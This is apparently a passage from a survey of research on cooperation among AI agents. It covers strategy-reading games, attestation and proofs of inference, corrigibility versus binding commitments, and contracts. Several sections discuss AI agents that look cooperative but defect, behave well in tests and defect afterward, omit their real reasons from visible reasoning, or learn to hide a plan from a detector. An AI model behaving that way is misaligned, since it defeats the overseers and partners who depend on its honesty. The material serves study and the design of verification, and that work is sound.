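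It is hard to tell how much of the cooperation depended on reading code. Programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterward. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler over time and settled on versions of tit for tat, which needs only the record of past moves. Ten rounds are enough for a player to punish a defection, so some cooperation could have emerged even if no agent had seen another's code. The agents did keep responding to the code they read between stages. When GPT-4o classified the programs, it judged only 9.9% to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

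Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner modeled a population in which agents that earn more than average become more common, to see which goals would last. In the Coin Game, payoff-seeking agents took over completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, and the starting mix determined which prevailed. A coalition that begins with cooperative agents might therefore keep them, at least in games where simple retaliation works.

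### Strategies in plain language

Glass argues that if a language model has to summarize an opponent's code anyway, the players might as well exchange summaries. In his Open-Strategy Dictator Game, a strategy is a short document in ordinary English. One of the two players, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally or takes them all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Every strategy played as dictator against every strategy, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

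A player who receives v units gets a payoff of ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The pair's total payoff is 4.11 if one player takes everything and 6.87 if they share. If everyone had always shared, which is the joint optimum, each of the nine strategies would have scored 61.8.

| Strategy | When it shares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | The recipient would share with it | 59.1 |
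| Cooperation coalition | The recipient is cooperative but not overly generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | The recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | The recipient follows norms of reciprocity | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | The recipient seems kind or cooperative | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | The recipient's decisions depend in a complex way on whom it faces | 52.9 |
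| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

All seven conditional strategies beat both unconditional ones, and the payoffs help explain why. A dictator gives up 0.68 by sharing, while the recipient gains 3.43, so receiving one share makes up for giving about five. If every unit were worth the same, sharing would move resources around without raising the total. Glass found that selfishness wins when sharing is worth any less than that, so his results do not carry over to principals competing for shares of a fixed total, as in Taylor's unit-sum games.

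Two of the conditional strategies, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, were in serious conflict. Cooperation coalition takes from players who are too generous, because their generosity sustains defectors. Chivalry protects those same players by taking from anyone who would exploit them. Both rules reward cooperators and punish defectors, yet each treats the other as an offender. When they meet, both take, and their two decisions together produce 8.2 instead of 13.7. The eight strategies other than Selfish made 64 decisions about one another and took in ten of them. These two rules account for eight of the ten.

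The disagreement has little effect on total payoffs. Glass modeled a population in which strategies with higher payoffs spread, and under strong selection he found two stable results. In one, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each make up a third of the population and Generous dies out. In the other, Generous survives because Chivalry protects it. About 80% of random starting populations led to the first result and 20% to the second, and total payoffs in the two differed by only 0.3%. Well-intentioned coalition members who can read each other's strategies perfectly may therefore still need to agree beforehand on how to treat third parties.

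Other judges mostly reached the same decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions (97.5%) and Claude Fable 5 on 78 (96.3%). All the disagreements were over borderline questions, such as whether Anti-exploiter was generous enough for Cooperation coalition to punish. A safety filter wrongly flagged the Chivalry document as a cybersecurity risk and blocked eight of Fable's decisions involving it, so another Claude model made those.

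Strategies written in plain language avoid a weakness of Tennenholtz's program, which defects if the other program differs from it by even a trivial edit. A judge that understands the text can recognize the same strategy in different words. Glass did not measure how much rewording a judge would tolerate, because each strategy in the tournament had only one wording. A judge can also misread a strategy, which would not happen with a sound proof. A cooperator that loses a share because a judge mistakes it for an exploiter loses about five times what it would save by wrongly taking once itself.

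A judge may also have to settle questions that the documents leave open. Suppose Mirror meets a copy of itself. Both sharing would satisfy its rule of treating the other as the other would treat it, but so would both taking. Claude chose sharing, comparing Mirror to tit for tat and calling it cooperative. Glass thinks this is probably what whoever wrote such a strategy would want. Löb's theorem settles the outcome for two FairBots, but here it depends on the judge's disposition, so the players would have to trust the judge as well as each other.

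### Cooperating with a similar agent

An agent might not need to understand another agent's strategy if it knows that the two of them tend to make the same choices. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write pairs of programs, each written independently, that would cooperate with sufficiently similar programs. Over ten 20-round games, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and once both had cooperated they almost always continued. Requiring similarity is less fragile than requiring identical text, but here one model wrote both programs from the same instructions, which also encouraged it to start by cooperating.

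In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, and went back to defecting at higher scores.

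The models that cooperated often treated the score as the probability s that the other player would make the same choice. If the other player defects the rest of the time, the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above make cooperating worth 2s and defecting worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. A few models assumed that the other player would make the opposite choice the rest of the time. Defecting is then worth 3 − 2s, so cooperating is better only when s is above 75%. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because one player's choice does not cause the other's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to raise the same objection and defected.

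A similarity score is also easy to abuse. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random noise. Some models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity for themselves, they cooperated more consistently but also systematically rated themselves as highly similar. Kundu and colleagues rank similarity signals among the three most effective methods tested so far, in a comparison including the contracts and mediators of *CoopEval* (2026). But an agent that cooperates with anyone who seems similar is vulnerable to an opponent that imitates it and then defects.

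### Learning to respond to another agent's policy

Researchers have also tried to build conditional behavior into how agents learn. In Lin and colleagues' method, o4-mini reads the other player's code, writes a program in response, and revises it using error messages and game scores. The agents quickly found the best outcome in three simple coordination games. In a harder game, where two agents had to collect food together, performance varied widely and fell in later stages. The results show that models can adapt their code to a partner's. But the players in all four games had the same interests, so the results don't show whether the models would keep commitments to a competitor.

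*Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which players choose numerical parameters instead of programs, and each player's behavior can depend on the other's parameters. This would let agents learn conditional strategies by the gradient methods used to train neural networks.

More information about the other player does not always help agents learn to cooperate. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple fixed strategies, and had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent it faced. These networks learned to cooperate, but networks that were told at the start that they faced another learner, or which fixed strategy they faced, ended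 up defecting against each other.

Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion. A network that adapts during a game can be extorted, because its opponent can reward it for cooperating more and still keep the larger share. When two networks extort each other, both learn to cooperate. A network that already knows its opponent does not need to adapt during the game, so it is harder to extort. The result shows that agents can be given useful information and fail to use it to cooperate conditionally. It is not a direct test of program equilibrium, since a learner was told only that it faced another learner and never saw its policy.

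Shaping how another agent learns can also benefit only one side. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) introduced ShapeLLM, a method for training language model agents to influence how their opponents learn. In some games the trained agents steered their opponents into play they could exploit, and in others both sides benefited.

### Stakes, hidden intentions and larger agents

The agents in these experiments played for points, and losing had no consequences for their principals. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner spent less than $50 on all their experiments. A government or firm with billions at stake could spend far more on finding code that looks cooperative but isn't, so deceptive agents' weak performance in these experiments is little evidence of how well deception would work when the stakes are high.

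Players in Glass's game also could not promise one thing and do another, because the judge carried out whatever strategy they had submitted. The nine documents together ran to about 500 words, whereas the behavior of a real AI system depends on a large neural network, its instructions, its memory and the tools it can use. No short document is likely to capture all of that.

Showing the other side the network itself would not solve the problem. Lin and colleagues point out that a policy network may have billions of parameters, and a network that took all of them as input would have to be even larger. If each network had to take the other's parameters as input, both would have to keep growing. The parameters are also a poor guide to behavior, because networks with very different parameters can behave alike. For example, rearranging a network's internal units reorders its parameters without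 changing what it does.

Agents could test each other instead, but this works only if the tests reveal how an agent will behave when it matters. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that have only partial information about each other. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to its opponent but makes a different move. The paper proves that players who do not randomize their choice of program can then sustain only the outcomes they could have sustained without any information, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. It also proves, for a specific proof system, Critch and colleagues' conjecture that a strict program exploits a lenient one.

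An AI system that can tell a test from a real decision can cooperate in every test and defect afterward. Greater transparency did lead to more cooperation in Duclaux and colleagues' experiments.

A principal could avoid exposing its whole AI system by having the system hand a decision to a short program or document that others can read. The other parties would then need to understand only the rule for that decision. They would still need evidence that this rule, rather than the system behind it, will determine the decision.

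## Proving which agent is running and that it will not be changed

Suppose A's AI system delegates a decision to a short program that cooperates if B's program does, and A sends B the program's text. B still has little reason to rely on the program. A might be running a different one. The program might match the text but leave the hard part of the decision to a neural network that nobody can predict. A might also replace the program later, or keep it running and use another agent to take what the program was meant to leave alone.

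So B has to find out which software is running, what that software will do, whether A can change it later, and whether A has other agents acting outside the deal. Good evidence on one of these questions does little to answer the others.

### Which software is running

Some processors can provide evidence about the software they run. They have a *trusted execution environment*, an area that the hardware encrypts and isolates so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter what happens inside. *Attestation* is cryptographic evidence from such hardware about which software is running. If A's agent runs on a processor of this kind, B can check it remotely:

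1. When the software loads, the processor computes a *measurement* of it. This is a hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint, because changing any part of the software almost certainly changes the hash.
2. B sends the processor a random number.
3. The processor produces a report containing the measurement, B's number, and the state of its own hardware and firmware. It signs the report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
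4. B checks the signature. B also checks that the report contains the random number, so that A can't pass off an old report as new. Finally, B compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expects.

Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which must supply reports of their own. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that a full check of a machine with one protected GPU takes about 1.2 seconds. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. The protection reduced output by 1–3% when they had configured the software well, and by 30–40% with some standard configurations. Both work for Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether an attacker could break the protection.

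The measurement has to cover the model, its instructions, any add-on that adjusts the model, and the tools the agent can use, because all of these affect the agent's behavior. Omega, a system that Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, combines the fingerprints of all these parts into one identity. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example of a change that a narrower measurement would miss. An agent with permission to write and test code might add a web browser from an online marketplace. Its program file would stay the same, so an attestation of that file alone would not detect the new tool. Zhou proposes a certificate that includes a fingerprint of the agent's model and complete set of tools. Any change to them voids the certificate until a person or organization authorizes the agent again.

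*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) tested such checks in a simulation where an agent from one organization sends a request to another. The receiving organization compared the calling agent's model, system prompt (its standing instructions) and one of its tools with approved versions. This comparison blocked every attempt to swap in a different model, all of which succeeded without it even though the caller's certificate was valid. It also blocked every edited system prompt, 73% of which otherwise got through. However, the simulation compared values inside a single process, with no hardware to confirm them. It also checked a request only when it first arrived, so agents that handled the request later were not checked.

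Attestation on real hardware also has gaps. A model too big for one GPU runs on several, and *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that attestation on NVIDIA's Blackwell B300 machines can't yet cover the software that manages the connections between GPUs or the tables that route data among them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of the field, lists attestation for chains of agents as an open problem. If A's agent passes work to a second agent, which passes it to a third, B needs evidence about all three and about the messages between them.

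Omega's threat model also excludes physical attacks and *side channels*, which are information leaks through things like timing. Confidential computing mostly protects a customer from the company that rents out the machine, and a large cloud company has a reputation to lose. In a deal between A and B, the machine may belong to A, who has a motive to tamper with it and can keep it in a laboratory for months. B would be safer if the agent ran in a neutral data center, though B would then have to trust its operator.

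### Proofs that do not depend on trusting a chip

A can also give B a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output. First A publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights, the numbers set in training. The commitment is a short fingerprint that A cannot later match to different weights. A then sends each output with a proof that the output follows from those weights and B's input. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a *zero-knowledge* proof.

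B can check such a proof without having the model and with far less work than running it. The prover encodes every step of the computation in equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points, so if even one step is false, the equations fail at almost every point. The prover has to commit to its values before it learns which random points the check will use. For the system described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the calculated chance that a false claim survives a round of checking is about 1 in 10³¹.

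Producing the proof is the slow part, although it has become faster. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), an earlier system took close to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Sable proves 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Proving the tokens still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing them.

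Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a 70- to 95-fold overhead for FlashProve.

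| Method | What B has to trust | Added cost | Hides A's weights from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation on well-configured GPUs | The hardware and its makers | 1–3% | Yes |
| Sable | The cryptography and the code that checks it | 41–50 times the original computation | No |
| FlashProve | The cryptography and the code that checks it | 70–95 times the original computation | Yes |

B needs to check exactly what a proof covers. Language models usually pick each token partly at random. If A controls the random numbers, A can rerun its agent until it defects, then send that answer with a valid proof. This would ruin any agreement in which agents cooperate with an agreed probability. Sable prevents this by deriving the random numbers from a number that B supplies. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check this step, and by default each of its proofs covers only one token.

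Models also normally use arithmetic that rounds slightly differently depending on how the hardware groups the calculations, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Because a proof needs one right answer, Sable converts the model to a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard text, the converted version's top choice for the next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. On two other models, the conversion lowered scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic by less than two percentage points. If B has studied only the original, a proof about the converted version describes a somewhat different agent from the one B studied.

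Spot-checking the computation is much faster than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to every intermediate value and then reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system takes 388 seconds to prove a whole computation on a 7-billion-parameter model. But a single path may miss a change elsewhere, so B would have to rely on repeated checks.

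With any of these methods, B learns only that a certain model is running, which is of little use if B knows nothing about how that model behaves. As Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) put it in *AI Identity*, a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Omega's designers assume that a component behaves as expected once the system has checked its fingerprint.

### What the software will do

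B's most obvious option is to test the agent. Attestation makes testing more useful, because A can let B question a copy inside protected hardware without giving B the weights. B can then check that the agent in the deal has the same fingerprint as the one it tested.

Testing can put a limit on how often an agent misbehaves, provided the tests resemble the situations that matter. An agent that misbehaves in a fraction ε of situations passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

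ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

So after 100 clean tests, B can be 95% confident that the agent misbehaves less than about 3% of the time, and after 1,000 tests, less than about 0.3%. (Zhou applies the same formula to a different check, in which a verifier reruns an agent's past computations to see whether it used the model it declared.) A 0.3% limit may be good enough for thousands of small trades, but it doesn't protect B from an agent that would defect only once, when the stakes are highest.

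Interpretability research might help. It tries to determine what a network is computing from its internal activity, which could reveal a plan to defect before the plan affected the agent's behavior. But researchers can't yet interpret all of a large network, so they could miss such a plan. A also has a motive to keep training its agent until B's detector stops flagging it, which might teach the network to hide the plan instead of dropping it.

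B could also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but a model can omit its real reasons. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces one of its reports, describes oversight as a combination of auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterward. As an outsider, B would struggle to do more than the audit, because A controls the records of what its agent does every day.

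Formal proof would be better than any of these, because it can cover every possible case. In a formal proof, a precise statement about a program is proved in steps that a computer checks. Until recently, proving things about real software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which the language model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that each program exits normally on any input below 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This holds in a mathematical model of one type of processor running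 Linux.

A may not soon be able to prove that its agent will keep its word, but Rice's theorem, which Zhou raises as an objection, doesn't rule out such a proof. The theorem implies that no single method can decide for every possible program whether its behavior has some property of interest. B needs a proof about only one program, and the library proofs show that such proofs are often possible.

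The harder problem is saying what to prove. "Exits without a memory error" has an exact definition, but nobody has written a definition of "negotiates in good faith" that a computer could check. Ordinary code is also easier to prove things about, because programmers divide it into parts with separate jobs, and a proof about the whole can build on proofs about the parts. Training a neural network produces billions of numbers with no such division. Researchers can prove some narrow facts about networks, such as that a small change in the input can't change a particular output. But whether a network intends to cheat B next year would depend on how it responds to a long series of future messages, and on what those messages mean in the world.

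B can ask for a proof about the ordinary code through which the network acts, which is simpler than the network itself. Suppose the network can propose payments, but only a small program holds the key to the account, and that program pays only B and never more than an agreed amount. A could prove this property and attest that the program is running. B would then be safe from unauthorized payments out of that account, whatever the network proposes. Omega and the system by Nguyen and Husain both place checks outside the model, but neither comes with such a proof. Nguyen and Husain's system contained 84% of attacks with all its checks switched on, up from 43% with none.

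Such a program can enforce only what it can detect. It can cap a payment or refuse to release a file. But if A has promised that its agent will do its best on a joint research project, the program cannot distinguish poor effort from an honest failure.

### Whether the principal can change it later

An attestation report describes the software that loaded when the machine started. A can stop the machine the next day and load different software. If B checks again, it will see a different fingerprint, but by then B may already have kept its side of the deal.

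Wei Dai sees a clash between coordination and corrigibility. Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible because nobody can be sure that training has given a system the right goals. But if A can rewrite its agent at any time, the agent's promise is worth no more than A's own.

Dai's argument is strongest for mergers. Suppose A's corrigible agent and an agent that answers to nobody want to put all their resources into a joint successor. If A keeps the right to change its agent's successors, A could redirect the joint agent after the other side has contributed its resources, so the other side would refuse to merge. If A gives up that right, A can't correct mistakes in the joint agent. Two corrigible agents that answer to different people face a similar problem. If either principal can change the joint agent alone, each risks having the other redirect it. A unified rival that obeys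 no principal has none of these difficulties, so corrigibility could be a handicap in competition with it.

The argument is weaker for deals short of a merger, because A can bind one decision and leave the rest of its AI system open to correction. For example, A could place $1 million under the control of an attested program that pays B if some goods arrive within a month and otherwise returns the money to A. A could still retrain or shut down the AI system that negotiated the purchase. However, A and B have to foresee what the program should do in every case, which is feasible for a purchase but much less so for a ten-year alliance.

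A right to shut an agent down is much more compatible with a commitment than a right to rewrite the agent, as long as stopping it returns both parties to where they started. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma, stopping A's program before either side has moved cancels the deal, so that each side gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get from cooperation. A then has no reason to stop a program that works, but can still stop one that doesn't. The danger to B is that A could redirect the program, or stop it after B has cooperated. Returning both parties to where they started isn't always possible, for example if B has already spent a year building a factory for the joint project.

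A deposit lets A keep full control, but A loses the deposit if B catches A defecting. With the same payoffs, A gains 1 by defecting while B cooperates, so if B is certain to catch it, a deposit worth more than 1 leaves A worse off for defecting. If B catches only a quarter of defections, the deposit has to be worth more than 4, which is twice what A gets from cooperating.

But a deposit also discourages honest corrections. Suppose A could gain $5 million by changing its agent, and has deposited $10 million to remove that temptation. A then discovers that the agent has misunderstood its instructions and will cost A $8 million. Fixing the agent would forfeit the deposit, so A loses less by leaving it alone. The parties could agree to return the deposit when the fault is genuine, but then A would have a reason to invent faults. B would have trouble detecting this, because a repair and a betrayal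 both replace one set of weights with another.

A third approach is to delay changes, so that A could alter its agent only after giving B a week's notice. Zhou's certificates would fit well with this, because a change of model or tools voids them, which alerts the partner. During the week, B can withdraw whatever it has at risk. A week is a long time to leave a faulty agent running, so A would want to keep the right to pause it at once and accept a delay only for replacing it with a new version. This works for arrangements that B can leave quickly. It does little for B if the damage is already done when the notice arrives, or if a pause is itself harmful, as it would be if A and B had promised to defend each other and A's agent were paused during an attack.

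A and B could also agree that the agent accepts an update only if both sign it. Obvious faults would be easy to fix, since both would sign. But a fault that benefits B gives B a reason to refuse, or to ask for something in return. Unanimous approval is harder to get in larger groups. If ten principals must all approve a correction, and each independently has a 95% chance of approving, it passes only about 60% of the time. Requiring seven of the ten would make corrections easier, but any seven could then rewrite the agent at the expense of the other three.

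These arrangements show that corrigible systems can make many useful commitments, mostly about things that are easy to describe and that each side can tolerate losing, but none of them refutes Dai's claim about mergers. To get other commitments, a coalition would have to accept that some of its agents are harder to correct than their principals would like.

### Agents outside the deal

Even if B has verified that A's agent runs the program A showed, that the program cooperates, and that nobody can change it without B's consent, A can still cheat by acting through somebody else.

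A person or firm with several agents, employees and bank accounts can make many moves, but the results on programs that read each other assume that the program's move is the player's only one. For example, firms A and B agree not to bid against each other for a piece of land, and each hands the decision to a program that the other can read. A's program stays out of the auction as promised, but a second AI system, working for a company that A secretly owns, buys the land. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, A has defected even though its program cooperated, so A gets 3 and B gets nothing.

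This is easier for software than for a person, who can only be in one place at a time. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that nobody can enforce a limit of one copy without tying it to particular hardware. The side agent could also be a different model, with no fingerprint that B would recognize. Certificates like those in Nguyen and Husain's system link an agent to its organization, but they don't expose an agent that applies under another name or never shows a certificate.

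B would do better here to check who controls the resource the deal is about, since A's agent may have nothing wrong with it for a closer inspection to find. If moving money out of an account requires a key, and only the attested program holds that key, A's other agents can't move the money. The same could work for control over a data center or access to a database. It wouldn't stop a side agent from lobbying a government, spreading rumors about B or breaking into B's computers, since none of these requires a key that the deal could reserve for the attested program.

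Sometimes B needs to know that A is *not* doing something, such as secretly training a more powerful model. Proofs of computation show that particular work took place. To show that it did nothing else, A would have to account for all its computing power. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could be part of a toolkit for verifying that developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development. With Sable's overhead, proving everything that a data center's models produce would take another 41 to 50 data centers. A could instead commit to a record of all its work and then prove a randomly chosen 1% of it, which would add only 41–50% to the original computing. But the record would cover only the machines that B knows about.

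That leaves promises by the principal. A can promise that nothing under its control, whether an AI system, an employee or a subsidiary, will bid for the land, and can put up a deposit. Courts are used to holding firms to promises like this, although Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction has yet settled who is liable for what an autonomous AI agent does. B would also have to show that the buyer was working for A, which would be difficult if the side agent was careful. The deal could remove the need for proof by making A forfeit its deposit if anyone outbids B. But then A would lose the deposit even if the winning bidder was a stranger, and B could collect it by getting a friend to buy the land.

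## Enforceable contracts and mediators that act for the parties

A deposit that A forfeits by breaking its word is a simple kind of contract. It can work even if B understands nothing about A's software, because A loses the deposit whatever its reasons for breaking its word. More generally, a *contract* is an enforceable agreement under which payments depend on what the parties do. A *mediator* is a third party that the parties may allow to act for them, following a rule they know in advance. A contract changes the payoffs from the parties' actions but leaves them free to choose, while a mediator chooses for them and leaves the payoffs unchanged.

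### Both devices in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose A and B sign a contract under which a player who defects while the other cooperates must pay the other 2. With the standard payoffs, the game becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Any payment *p* above 1 makes cooperating the better choice for each of them, whatever the other does. A lone defector gets 3 − *p*, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating, and a lone cooperator gets *p*, which is more than the 1 it would get by defecting too. When both cooperate, nobody pays.

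Now suppose there is no contract, but each player can delegate its move to a mediator. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, the mediator defects for that player.

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delegates, A does best by delegating too, so delegation by both is an equilibrium. Delegating also never leaves a player worse off than defecting, because the mediator defects on the player's behalf unless the other player has delegated too. The mediator acts like a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate back, except that the players rely on a third party instead of reading each other's code.

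Contracts can achieve some things that mediators can't. Suppose A can do B a favor worth 10 to B, but would have to give up 1 to do it. No mediator can help, because A has nothing to gain from the favor. If a contract commits B to pay 5 for it, both are better off. But a contract needs a currency that both sides value, someone who can find out what each party did, and a way to collect payment. A mediator needs none of these, but the parties must be able to let it take the action for them.

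### Who writes the contract

So far, A and B have signed a contract that suited them both. If they wrote their own, each would look for terms that favored it. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain freely will agree on contracts that lead to an efficient outcome, and many economists came to accept this. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied games in which each player can first announce binding promises of the form "if we end up doing this, I will pay you that". They found that the players may fail to cooperate even when everyone knows all the payoffs, contracts cost nothing to write, and enforcement is perfect.

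In their main example, two people each decide whether to spend 5 on one unit of a public good. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 2. If only one does, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which seems to have an easy solution. Each person promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, so that contributing is at least as good for each of them as not contributing.

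But if B makes this promise, A can do better by promising B slightly more than 1 for every contribution, whether B or A makes it. Having to pay B for A's own contribution makes contributing a bad choice for A, and B can see this. B can then either get nothing or contribute alone, which leaves B slightly above 0 after A's payment. So B contributes and A doesn't. A ends up with almost 3, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

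B could do the same to A. Each can secure almost 3 by manipulating the other, but they have only 4 to share, so no pair of promises that gets both to contribute is stable. Jackson and Wilkie prove that every equilibrium of this example is inefficient.

The result depends on the payoffs. In the standard prisoner's dilemma used above, A would have to pay B at least 1 to cooperate while A defects. That leaves A with at most 3 − 1 = 2, which is no more than it gets from mutual cooperation. By Jackson and Wilkie's criterion, the players can therefore sustain cooperation with unilateral promises, though the criterion is only just met. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) cite earlier work that also found that the efficient outcome cannot be achieved in certain prisoner's dilemmas.

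Promises can also lead to a worse outcome in a game that would have gone well without them. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give the example of two drivers heading toward each other. The total payoff is highest when A swerves and B goes straight, which gives A 1 and B 2, and neither driver would gain by changing only their own choice. If B swerves and A goes straight, A gets 2 and B gets 0. A can bring about this second outcome by promising to pay B 20 if A swerves while B goes straight. A would then lose too much by swerving, so B has to swerve instead. A gains 1, B loses 2, and A never pays the 20.

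### Consent and small steps

*Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003) shows that letting each side refuse the other's payments isn't enough to solve the problem in Jackson and Wilkie's example. A will contribute only if A would owe B compensation for not contributing and B has agreed to accept it. A can then set the compensation at 1.5, refuse all payments from B, and not contribute. B still does better by contributing, so A gets 2.5 and B gets 0.5.

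Cooperation becomes possible once the payments depend on one another, as in another of Yamada's schemes. Each player's acceptance can depend on what the others have offered, and the agreed payments take effect only if everyone accepts. If A changes its offer, B rejects it, and the players return to the original game without payments. Any efficient outcome can then be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least as much as in some equilibrium of the game without contracts.

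Requiring consent means some good deals will fail because one side says no. In the laboratory experiments of *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict*, binding side payments reduced conflict, but 30% of the people who received a binding offer rejected it. Theory had predicted that they would accept even settlements that strongly favored the other side.

Geffner and colleagues replace the single round of promises with many small rounds. In each round, every player may add to its promises, up to a cap. The players then vote on whether to continue, and the process ends if any player votes "no". They then play the game with the promises they have made so far.

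One of their examples can be read as two firms deciding whether to adopt a new technical standard. If both keep the old one, each gets 0. If both switch, A gets 10 and B gets −3. If only one switches, both get −2. Both could gain from switching if A compensated B, but in a single round A has no reason to offer more than 1, the smallest payment that makes switching a best reply for B if A switches. B would then end up with −2, which is worse than the 0 it would get if both kept the old standard.

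With a cap of 1 per round, A can promise B 1 more in each of six rounds, payable only if both firms switch. They then switch and get 4 and 3. If either departs from the schedule, they stop and keep the old standard. The cap makes this threat work because no single round of promises is large enough to rule out "both keep the old standard" as an equilibrium.

Geffner and colleagues prove that this works in any game with finitely many moves, provided the players start from an equilibrium that small changes in the payoffs would shift only slightly. If the cap is small enough, the players can reach the largest possible total payoff, divided in any way that leaves each of them better off than in the original equilibrium. The condition on the starting point is necessary. In another example, a player can eliminate the fallback with one small promise and reduce the other's payoff from 5 to 2.

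The theorem shows that good outcomes are possible, but players could still end up in a bad one or disagree about which good one to aim for. Small steps limit the damage because anyone can stop after the first round, before the promises have changed the game much. This makes the procedure attractive for principals who don't trust each other's AI systems to draft contracts. A smaller cap requires more rounds, which would tire human negotiators but matters much less for software.

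Unilateral promises may work better in larger groups. Yamada reports that Jackson and Wilkie found that such promises can support every efficient outcome when there are three or more players.

### Tests with learning agents and language models

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) developed a form of contracting for agents that learn by trial and error. According to *CoopEval*'s summary of the result, some versions leave only equilibria that maximize the total payoff, but the gains may be divided very unequally.

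*CoopEval* compares contracts and mediators with two better-known ways of sustaining cooperation, repetition and reputation. With repetition, the same players meet again and remember what happened. With reputation, players change partners but can see how a new partner has behaved before. In both, the chance of another round was 80%.

*CoopEval* proves that if a game has an equilibrium that every player likes less than some other outcome, contracts or mediators let the players reach the better outcome in a *subgame perfect* equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, nobody would gain by deviating at any stage, even after something unexpected has happened. The paper proves the same for repetition, and for reputation with full records, provided the game is likely enough to continue.

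The proof for mediators generalizes the rule in the table above. If all players delegate, the mediator plays everyone's part in the better outcome. Otherwise, it plays the original equilibrium for those who delegated. The proof for contracts uses a payment larger than anything a player could gain by deviating. Each player who does its part collects this payment from every other player, so the payments cancel out when all do their part. But the theorem doesn't rule out bad outcomes. In the dilemmas the researchers tested, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject any contract and defect.

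They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each had instructions to maximize its own points. The models played four games:

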